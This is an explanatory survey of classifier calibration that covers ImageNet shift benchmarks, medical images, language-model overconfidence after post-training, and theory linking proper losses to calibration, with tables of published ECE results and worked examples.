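Classifiers often have to work on data that differ from their training data, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers imitate such shifts with altered versions of ImageNet:

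- ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, collected in the same way as the originals.
- ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a 50-layer ResNet misclassified.

Minderer and colleagues found that both errors and ECE generally rose as images became more corrupted, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet images, but in most families they were better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. Vishniakov and colleagues found the same reversal in ConvNeXt models trained on labelled images. From the smallest model to the largest, ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.031 on ImageNet and fell from 0.073 to 0.023 on ImageNet-R.

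In the recent networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, ECE fell as the images became more corrupted, although accuracy fell too. ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet for the recent networks, but 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

This improvement does not mean that the recent networks became better at judging their own accuracy. Under distribution shift, a network's confidence usually falls by less than its accuracy. In an overconfident network this widens the gap, but in an underconfident one it first closes the gap. An invented example shows the effect, and also what happens if someone fits a temperature on the clean images:

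| Test images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Mildly corrupted | 75% | 70% | −5 | 80% | +5 |
| Severely corrupted | 55% | 56% | +1 | 67% | +12 |

Without scaling, the network looks best calibrated on severely corrupted images, where its underconfidence happens to cancel the overconfidence caused by the shift. Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on clean images by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on corrupted images, so the network goes from nearly calibrated to badly overconfident on the severely corrupted ones.

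Temperature scaling also made EVA's calibration worse on ImageNet-C, raising its ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5 compared with leaving the outputs unchanged. More flexible recalibration methods also raised it at these levels. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped on ImageNet-V2 but hurt on ImageNet-A, which has a more severe shift. It generally still helped ResNet and ViT on both datasets. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of overconfident networks, which is also the right correction under shift.

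Minderer and colleagues had described this effect four years earlier in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only clearly underconfident family in their study. Its ECE also fell on corrupted images, but after temperature scaling it rose with the severity of the corruption, as it did for every other family. They argued that such networks are biased towards the level of shift at which their confidence is right, rather than better calibrated in general.

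The recent networks may still have an advantage under shift. Hekler and colleagues report that the gap between confidence and accuracy changed less in the recent networks than in the older ones, and that the recent networks had a lower ECE under severe shift even after recalibration. Their higher accuracy may partly explain this, since the 2021 study found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

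### Shifts outside ImageNet

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic dataset shifts, such as new scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from new places. Two of the tasks, detecting tumours in microscope images and detecting disease in chest X-rays, had two classes. Some models started from random weights, and others from large pretrained networks such as CLIP.

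The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated on the original data and under shift. The researchers repeated the comparison with models of different sizes and attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than size. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that more pretraining data had no consistent effect, but that study fine-tuned every BiT network on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images. Pretraining probably matters more when a task has fewer images of its own, because a network trained from scratch can memorize a small set more easily.

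The choice of which version of a model to keep may also have contributed. For the networks trained from scratch, the researchers kept the version with the highest validation accuracy (averaged over the classes), which is often overconfident.

They also improved temperature scaling under shift by adding photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes, to the images used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. Calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, but on several it got worse on the original data. The likely reason is that no confident answer is right for a texture, so including textures favours a higher temperature, which makes the network less confident everywhere. Lower confidence helps on shifted data but can hurt on the original data.

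Averaging the outputs of three models involved the same trade-off. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the average gave better calibration on the original data. Averaging usually lowers confidence when models disagree, so the average of individually calibrated models can be underconfident. Scaling the average corrects this on the original data but removes the reduction in confidence that helps under shift.

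Rankings of networks may not carry over to shifted data either. In the 2021 study, the models with the best combinations of accuracy and ECE on ImageNet also had the best combinations on its altered versions. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the ranking of pretrained networks that analyse satellite images differed under simulated changes in conditions. Networks that performed almost identically on clean images lost different amounts of accuracy and calibration.

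### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four sets of medical images:

| Data set | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | over 5,000 | pneumonia or not |
| Skin photographs | 10,015 | seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | four diagnoses |

On all four, ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and had a lower ECE than the two transformers. On ImageNet, by contrast, ConvNeXt and BEiT were both poorly calibrated before scaling. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because they detect edges, textures and other local patterns well.

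This comparison is better controlled than the one on ImageNet because the same team fine-tuned all four networks in the same way, first training only a new final layer and then the whole network. But it included only two networks of each type, and their pretraining still differed. The convolutional networks were also more accurate, so their lower ECE may result from fitting the task better.

The breast ultrasound result is especially uncertain. If a fifth of the 780 images were in the test set, each of the 15 bins would have about ten images, and a perfectly calibrated network with 90% accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.07 by chance. A small validation set also makes recalibration unreliable, which may be why it helped less on the ultrasound images than on the skin photographs. Across the four data sets, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, whereas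 isotonic regression and splines had worked best on ImageNet.

When the researchers then corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose with the number of errors for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on corrupted ImageNet images. They conclude that the earlier pattern came from the networks' training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from their designs. However, the fine-tuned networks also started from pretrained weights, so the final stage of training could be just as important.

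### What made the newer networks underconfident

Hekler and colleagues state that they did not investigate causes. They list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible ones, and say that separating them would require large training experiments. Their choice of networks does allow some explanations to be narrowed down:

| Network | Type | Pretraining | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
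| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | older |
| Swin | transformer | none | older |
| ViT | transformer | ImageNet-21k | older |
| BEiT | transformer | ImageNet-22k, with parts of the images hidden | recent, underconfident |
| EVA | transformer | ImageNet-22k, with parts of the images hidden | recent, underconfident |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | ImageNet-22k | recent, underconfident |

The underconfident group includes both convolutional networks and transformers, so neither type is the common cause. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, also called ImageNet-22k, is not enough to cause the underconfidence, because ViT was pretrained on essentially the same images and did not show the same underconfidence. Learning to fill in hidden parts of images can't be the common cause either, because ConvNeXt was not pretrained that way.

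Vishniakov and colleagues and Hekler and colleagues both tested the base size of ConvNeXt, and both describe it as pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the standard one. Yet the first group measured an ECE of 0.025 and an accuracy of 85.5%, and the second an ECE of 0.094 and an accuracy of 86.2%. The choice of bins can't explain the difference in ECE, because if a network is underconfident throughout, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence, whatever the bins. The two groups must have used different versions of the network or prepared the images differently. The ECE of 0.094 therefore applies to one trained model and setup, not to the ConvNeXt design in general.

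The most plausible explanation is the training recipe, especially label smoothing, mixup and similar methods. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the clearly underconfident family in the 2021 study, was the only family trained with label smoothing. When Minderer and colleagues varied label smoothing while keeping the architecture fixed at EfficientNet-B4, more smoothing lowered confidence. They found a similar effect in ResNets.

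The effect can be large when developers combine several such methods. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports on four networks trained with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. Accuracy exceeded average confidence by 0.13 to 0.18 in all four, and the networks were underconfident in almost every bin, even though their training also included a calibration penalty. The paper has no matching networks trained without these methods, so it can't show how much each contributed.

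One could test this directly by fine-tuning the same pretrained ConvNeXt with and without label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, then comparing each model's average confidence with its accuracy. If these techniques cause the nine-point gap, most of it should disappear in the model fine-tuned without them.

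## Language models before and after post-training

Developers train most language models in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training turns the result into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. On multiple-choice questions, large pretrained models are usually well calibrated, while their post-trained versions are usually overconfident. Both versions have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the change must come from post-training.

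### Answer letters as classes

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text is a question with four lettered options, followed by "Answer:". The model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are then class probabilities, like those of an image classifier. If they are 0.56, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.03, the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. Researchers often divide each letter's probability by the total for the four letters, 0.80, which gives A a confidence of 0.70.

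There is also a two-class version, in which the text contains a question, a proposed answer, and an instruction to say whether the answer is true or false. The probability of "True", known as P(True), serves as f(x), and the label is 1 if the proposed answer is correct.

An assistant can also write that it is 90% sure. This stated confidence is part of the generated text and need not match the token probabilities. A model could give the letter A a probability of 0.99 and still write "70% sure", so results on one kind of confidence don't necessarily apply to the other.

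### Fine-tuned transformers in 2020

In 2020, researchers usually turned a pretrained transformer into a classifier by adding an output layer and fine-tuning the network with cross-entropy on labelled cases. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, did this with BERT and RoBERTa, and compared them with two smaller networks that had no such pretraining. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The others were to recognize duplicate questions (two classes) and to choose the best of four continuations. These are the ECEs with ten bins, averaged over five runs:

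| Network | Parameters | Sentence relations | Duplicate questions | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 million | 1.02% | 3.37% | 5.98% |
| ESIM | 4 million | 1.33% | 3.65% | 7.01% |
| BERT | 110 million | 2.54% | 2.71% | 2.49% |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 1.93% | 2.33% | 1.76% |

The pretrained networks were the most accurate on all three tasks and the best calibrated on two. They were far larger than the others but did not show the strong overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in large image networks. Temperature scaling lowered every ECE to about 1%, with the best temperatures between 0.99 and 1.39. Label smoothing raised the ECEs to between 6% and 10%.

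The results were worse on unfamiliar data. On a harder version of the continuation task, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% to 42% and its ECE rose to 11.9%. With label smoothing, its ECE on the harder version was only 2.1%, probably because smoothing lowered its confidence, which happened to offset the effect of the shift, as in the underconfident image networks.

Other early findings were less favourable. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a pretrained model that writes out its answers, was not well calibrated on question answering. According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Dan and Roth found in 2021 that smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions than larger ones.

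### Size and question format

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four pretrained models without fine-tuning them for the task. The models had between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad test collections, and from three smaller sets. They computed ECE for the chosen answer with ten equal-mass bins.

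Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, the opposite of what Dan and Roth found for fine-tuned models. Showing the model five solved examples first also improved calibration. Accuracy and ECE were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the good calibration did not depend on the tasks being easy.

Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. To be well calibrated, the models had to see the options before choosing a letter. Otherwise the probability of one answer is split among different phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". This splitting may partly explain the poor result for T5, since phrasing each answer in several ways improved calibration in that study. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest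 model chose that option too rarely. On true-or-false questions the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar improvement from one generation to the next on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which the models assigned a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

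### Why a reward for correct answers leads to overconfidence

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, a proper loss, but a reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and given everything the model has learned, the first is right with probability 0.7. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

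This rises steadily with q, so the reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer:

| Probability of the likelier answer, q | Expected reward | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.70 | infinite |

Suppose a model's reward is the probability it assigns to the correct label, and one of two labels is correct 70% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that label the calibrated probability of 0.7, but the expected reward there is only 0.58, compared with 0.7 for a prediction of 1. Maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing the absolute difference between label and prediction, which is not a proper loss. Unlike the overconfidence of image networks, this problem does not require overfitting and would occur even with unlimited training data.

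Real post-training is more complicated. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. They usually also penalize large departures from the pretrained model, which keeps the probabilities from reaching 0 and 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier research on another cause of overconfidence, which is that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

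Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on all three test sets. RLHF had therefore acted much like multiplying the logits by 2.5, which would turn a probability of 0.7 on a two-option question into 0.89. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that a temperature cannot correct.

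OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also compared the model before and after post-training. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), the report showed a higher ECE after post-training but did not examine how the distribution of probabilities had changed.

### Newer open models

Researchers can repeat this comparison on models whose developers publish the weights of both versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did so for six models on MMLU. They also tested whether the worse calibration after post-training comes from the chat format, which marks the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's.

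| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
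| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The test set was probably small, since most of the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. With 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.06 by chance, so most of the pretrained models may be better calibrated than the table suggests. Noise can't account for the increases in ECE for the Qwen3 4B and Gemma models.

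The paper describes its ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the reported values are more consistent with an ECE computed only from the probability of the chosen answer. For Gemma 3 4B with the chat format, the ECE is almost equal to the error rate of 0.419, as it would be if the model gave nearly every chosen answer a probability of 1. An ECE covering all four options would then be about half as large.

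On this reading, the larger models' lower ECEs come mostly from their higher accuracy. With the chat format, ECE was a little over half of the error rate for both Llama models, 82% and 89% of it for the Qwen models, and close to 100% for the Gemma models. Models of very different sizes from the same developer were about equally overconfident relative to their error rates, so the developers' training methods probably mattered more here than size.

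Müller, Popovič and colleagues also found differences between developers. They tested up to 20 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In most families, the post-trained model put almost all its probability on one letter, whatever the question, though the Mistral models were a notable exception. They argue that recalibration can't repair these probabilities, because they no longer show which answers are more likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues had warned about this more serious kind of damage.

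The same study covers reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter. In Qwen3 and in smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probabilities stayed spread out, and these models were often calibrated at least as well as the pretrained models. The researchers observed that these models weigh several options in their reasoning, but had no access to the training methods and could not test the cause. The Magistral result is less certain because the model's reasoning often failed to end, so the researchers had to cut it off and add a sentence asking for a letter.

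The probability a reasoning model gives its final answer letter is a questionable measure of its uncertainty. Once the model has written "so the answer must be C", the probability of the letter C is close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Post-training without rewards may harm calibration less. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more data sets than it worsened on. The models learned from example answers, so this result is consistent with the reward explanation. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy can still cause overconfidence if it goes on too long, as it did for Llama on school science questions.

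### Calibration over meanings

Answer letters only work for questions with listed options. For open questions, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines calibration over meanings. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and group those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so it is 0.7 if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris. The prediction is correct if that group matches the reference answer, and confidence calibration then has its usual meaning.

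The paper also predicts when this calibration should appear. Suppose the confidence is 0.7 on a set of questions where only 60% of the largest groups are correct. The model could lower its cross-entropy by giving less probability to every phrasing of its most common answer. The paper argues that pretraining makes such easy improvements, and supports this with a theorem linking calibration to the loss. But the model would have to shift its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes any of them, although it need not predict which answer is correct.

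This condition should hold for direct answers but often fails for step-by-step reasoning, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. Under this argument, there is no reason to expect models trained on rewards to be calibrated, since their training does not minimize cross-entropy.

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four data sets contained factual questions, and the other two contained school and mostly competition-level mathematics.

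| Version | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | nearly always well calibrated | underconfident |
| Post-trained | often overconfident | underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

To see how reasoning leads to underconfidence, suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 make different mistakes. The most common answer is correct, but its confidence is 0.6. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% while the average confidence is about 60%.

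The most direct evidence on whether the training objective affects calibration comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were both better calibrated than a third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule. The third version also had more training, so the objective was not the only difference.

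To test the condition directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's distribution of answers in three response styles. Calibration error was generally larger where the add-ons predicted poorly, which was mainly in step-by-step reasoning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that size made no clear difference to the calibration of pretrained models that answered directly, and that even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were clearly better calibrated, but they used lettered options, a format that small models may handle badly. The two papers also differ on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The first expects miscalibration there because the training text often repeats popular errors, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found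 that large models were well calibrated when they could see the options.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about reasoning. They sampled ten long answers per prompt from 12 post-trained models, 685,000 in all, and measured how often the answers agreed. They report that this agreement was well calibrated even on graduate-level science questions, where P(True) and stated confidence failed. However, one of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always 0.2 below its confidence. They also handled multiple-choice questions differently, having the model judge each option separately. Their results show that agreement between samples remains informative after post-training, but don't rule out the over- and underconfidence the earlier study found.

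### Rewards and corrections that preserve uncertainty

One possible remedy is to include a proper loss in the reward. Suppose the model states a confidence q with its answer. It earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. If p = 0.7, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40. The reward still favours accuracy, because the expected reward at q = p is p², which is largest for the most likely answer. However, the reward calibrates only the stated confidence. The model still earns the most by giving the most likely answer every time, so its token probabilities can collapse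 as before.

Other methods correct the model's calibration after post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained version to recalibrate the post-trained one without changing its parameters. This requires access to the pretrained version.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose changing only the prompt, by moving the model's answer into the user's message. They found that post-trained models gave a higher P(True) to an answer presented as the assistant's own than to the identical answer in the user's message, by an average of 0.158 across the six models. Moving the answer lowered ECE by 0.098 on average, but by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B.

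### Models that return only text

If a provider returns only text, outsiders can't see the probabilities of answer letters. If it also keeps the pretrained version private, they can't measure what post-training changed. Even the 2026 studies of token probabilities used open models released in 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models.

Repeated sampling can partly substitute for direct access to a model's probabilities. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, that answer's share of 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.065. Sampling is much less useful near certainty, because an answer with probability 0.99 will appear in all 50 samples about 60% of the time, so it often looks the same as one with probability 0.9999. The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which the user may not control.

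Stated confidence is easier to collect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 11 models, including the closed models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of answers were correct.

Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the difficulty of the questions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability, computed from US life tables, was 9.6%. Stated confidence apparently changes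 less with difficulty than accuracy does, so the same model can look overconfident in a study with hard questions and underconfident in a study with easy ones.

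## When minimising a proper loss guarantees calibration

Minimising a proper loss doesn't always produce calibrated probabilities, though many practitioners assume it does. An older scikit-learn user guide, for example, said that logistic regression is well calibrated "by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". The true probabilities minimise every proper loss, but most families of models don't contain them, and the best predictor in such a family can be miscalibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample and prove that a predictor is well calibrated only if applying a smooth function to its output can't lower its loss by much.

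### A logistic regression that is miscalibrated

In the counterexample, the input x is a single number. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability that a case is positive is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

Logistic regression outputs σ(ax + b). By symmetry the best b is 0, and the slope with the lowest cross-entropy is a ≈ 1.45. This curve rises smoothly, so it can't follow the steps:

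| x | True probability | Best logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Each output occurs at only one x, so the share of positives among cases with that output is the true probability at that x. Of the cases with an output of 0.79, only half are positive. The exact ECE is about 0.12. Overfitting does not cause this miscalibration, because the curve is the best one for the whole population.

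The logistic family even contains a perfectly calibrated predictor. With a = b = 0 the output is always 0.5, which matches the overall share of positives, but the cross-entropy is much higher:

| Predictor | Calibration error | Refinement error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.078 | 0.347 | 0.424 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

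The rising curve has 0.078 more calibration error than the constant but 0.347 less refinement error, so a miscalibrated predictor minimises the loss.

At that minimum, the derivatives of the loss with respect to b and a are zero, so E[y − f(x)] = 0 and E[x(y − f(x))] = 0. The first equation means that the average output equals the overall share of positives. Calibration requires more: among the cases that receive any given output, the share of positives must equal that output. These two equations can't ensure that. The current scikit-learn guide makes a more cautious claim, that logistic regression is "more likely" to be well calibrated. It also notes that the data in its example come from a logistic model, so the family there contains the true probabilities.

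Recalibration can fail for the same reason. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives the example of Platt scaling, which can distort calibrated outputs when applied to probabilities, as in the 2005 study.

### The exact condition

A predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of its output lowers its expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. Strictly proper means that the true probability is the only prediction with the lowest expected loss, as it is for cross-entropy and squared loss. In symbols, the condition is that

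E[loss of f(x)] ≤ E[loss of κ(f(x))] for every function κ from [0, 1] to [0, 1].

First suppose that f is calibrated, and consider all the cases with output v. A share v of them are positive, so v is the single prediction with the lowest expected loss for this group. Replacing v with κ(v) can't lower the group's loss. This holds for every v, so applying κ can't lower the average loss over all cases either.

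Suppose f is not calibrated, and let κ(v) be the share of positives among the cases with output v. Replacing each output v with κ(v) lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ, because the loss is strictly proper, and changes nothing elsewhere. Since f is miscalibrated, the two differ for a positive share of cases, so the average loss falls.

This is the case of Berta and colleagues' split in which the calibration error is 0. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to Foster and Vohra (1998), who proved it for squared loss.

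In the counterexample, the best κ changes outputs below 0.19 to 0, outputs above 0.81 to 1, and everything in between to 0.5. This lowers the cross-entropy from 0.424 to 0.347. No κ lowers the constant predictor's loss, even though that loss is twice the lowest possible. The condition compares a predictor only with modified versions of itself, so a predictor can meet it while being far from the true probabilities.

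Some families, such as decision trees, allow any such modification. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and assigns one probability to each leaf. Applying κ changes only these probabilities, so the result is still a tree of the same size. The tree with the lowest expected loss on the population must therefore be calibrated. Neural networks can't represent every κ, because κ can jump at any number of points. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also prove an approximate version of the result for smooth functions.

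### The post-processing gap

The approximate version allows only functions of the form κ(v) = v + η(v), where κ(v) stays between 0 and 1 and the adjustment η changes by at most |u − v| between any two outputs u and v. Such a κ can merge two nearby outputs or double the distance between them, but it can't reverse their order or introduce a jump. The post-processing gap is the largest drop in expected squared loss that these functions can achieve:

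pGap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − min over κ of E[(y − κ(f(x)))²].

The theorem relates this gap to the smooth calibration error (smCE), the largest value of E[w(f(x))(y − f(x))] over weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the output:

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 · smCE(f).

The proof expands a square. Writing f for f(x) and η for η(f(x)), the squared loss after the adjustment is

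E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[η(y − f)] + E[η²].

For the upper bound, every allowed η is a valid weight function, so E[η(y − f)] is at most smCE. The last term is never negative, so no allowed adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 2 · smCE.

The lower bound uses the weight function w that attains the smooth calibration error β. The adjustment η = βw is allowed because β is at most 1. The middle term of the expansion is then −2β², and the last is β²E[w²], which is at most β², so the loss falls by at least β². Moving any adjusted output outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to the label and lowers the loss further.

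If smooth functions can lower a predictor's squared loss by at most 0.0004, for example, its smooth calibration error is at most √0.0004 = 0.02. Two small examples from the paper, here with numbers filled in, show that neither bound can be improved in general:

| Predictor | smCE² | pGap | 2 · smCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0.52 for every case, half are positive | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Outputs 0.49 for all negatives and 0.51 for all positives | 0.00002 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 |

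Because the lower bound squares the calibration error, correcting a small error may barely lower the loss. In the first row, every output is 0.02 too high, but correcting this lowers the squared loss by only 0.0004. It would take about 10,000 test cases for a drop of that size to be twice its standard error. A smooth calibration error of 0.1 is easier to detect, since correcting it lowers the squared loss by at least 0.01. A developer who is satisfied that the loss can't fall noticeably has therefore ruled out large calibration errors, but not small ones.

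A model can also have a small gap and a large ECE. The second row shows this for the earlier example with two inputs, where the ECE is 0.49. The logistic regression above is a milder case. Its errors change sign three times between its lowest and highest outputs, too often for a smooth weight function to match, so its smooth calibration error is only about 0.012, a tenth of its ECE.

Gopalan and colleagues show that a predictor with a small smooth calibration error can still have a large avoidable loss under some proper losses. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.51 for all healthy patients and 0.49 for all ill ones, and a hospital treats everyone above 0.5. Every decision is wrong, but swapping the two outputs would make them all right. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0051, because a smooth function can merge these outputs but not swap them. The hospital's loss, 1 for a wrong decision and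 0 for a right one, is proper but jumps at 0.5. One remedy is to add random noise to the outputs before making decisions. Noise of up to 0.07 in either direction would reduce the share of wrong decisions here from 100% to about 57%.

### Cross-entropy and logits

Simply replacing squared loss with cross-entropy in the definition of the gap does not work. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, equally often, and the predictor outputs ε and 1 − ε. As ε approaches 0, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but both the cross-entropy and the amount by which recalibration can reduce it grow without limit.

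For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the adjustment to the logit z, before the sigmoid. The new logit is z + η(z), where η changes no faster than z and never exceeds 4 in size. This suits neural networks, since additional layers would normally go before the sigmoid as well. The corresponding error measure, the dual smooth calibration error, uses weight functions of the logit that change at most a quarter as fast as the logit does. The quarter is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The theorem becomes

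2 · (dual smCE)² ≤ gap ≤ 4 · (dual smCE).

The dual error is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error, so a cross-entropy gap of 0.0008 also guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.02.

Temperature scaling is one of the allowed adjustments if T is at least 0.5 and no logit moves by more than 4. If it lowers a two-class network's cross-entropy on the population by 0.04, for example, the dual error is at least 0.01. But temperature scaling may not lower the cross-entropy even when the dual error is above zero. In the logistic counterexample, the best temperature is exactly 1 because the slope is already optimal, but another smooth adjustment lowers the cross-entropy from 0.424 to 0.382. It sets all logits between −0.9 and 0.9 to 0, and replaces each of the others with twice its distance from that range, keeping its sign.

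### Why deep networks might meet the condition

Logistic regression fails here because its logit has to be a straight line in x. A network with two hidden units can do much better. Suppose one unit computes how far x is above 1 and the other computes how far x is below −1. If the output layer multiplies the difference by 20, the logit is 0 between −1 and 1 and large in magnitude at both ends. The cross-entropy is then 0.357, close to the minimum of 0.347.

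Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons why larger networks might end up with a small gap:

| Proposed reason | What researchers have proved | What remains heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Added layers can represent the function | Exact minimization gives a small error at most network sizes | Real training comes close to the minimum |
| Regularized minimization permits the function | A small penalty guarantees a small gap if the family allows the adjustments | Gradient descent on networks acts like such a penalty |
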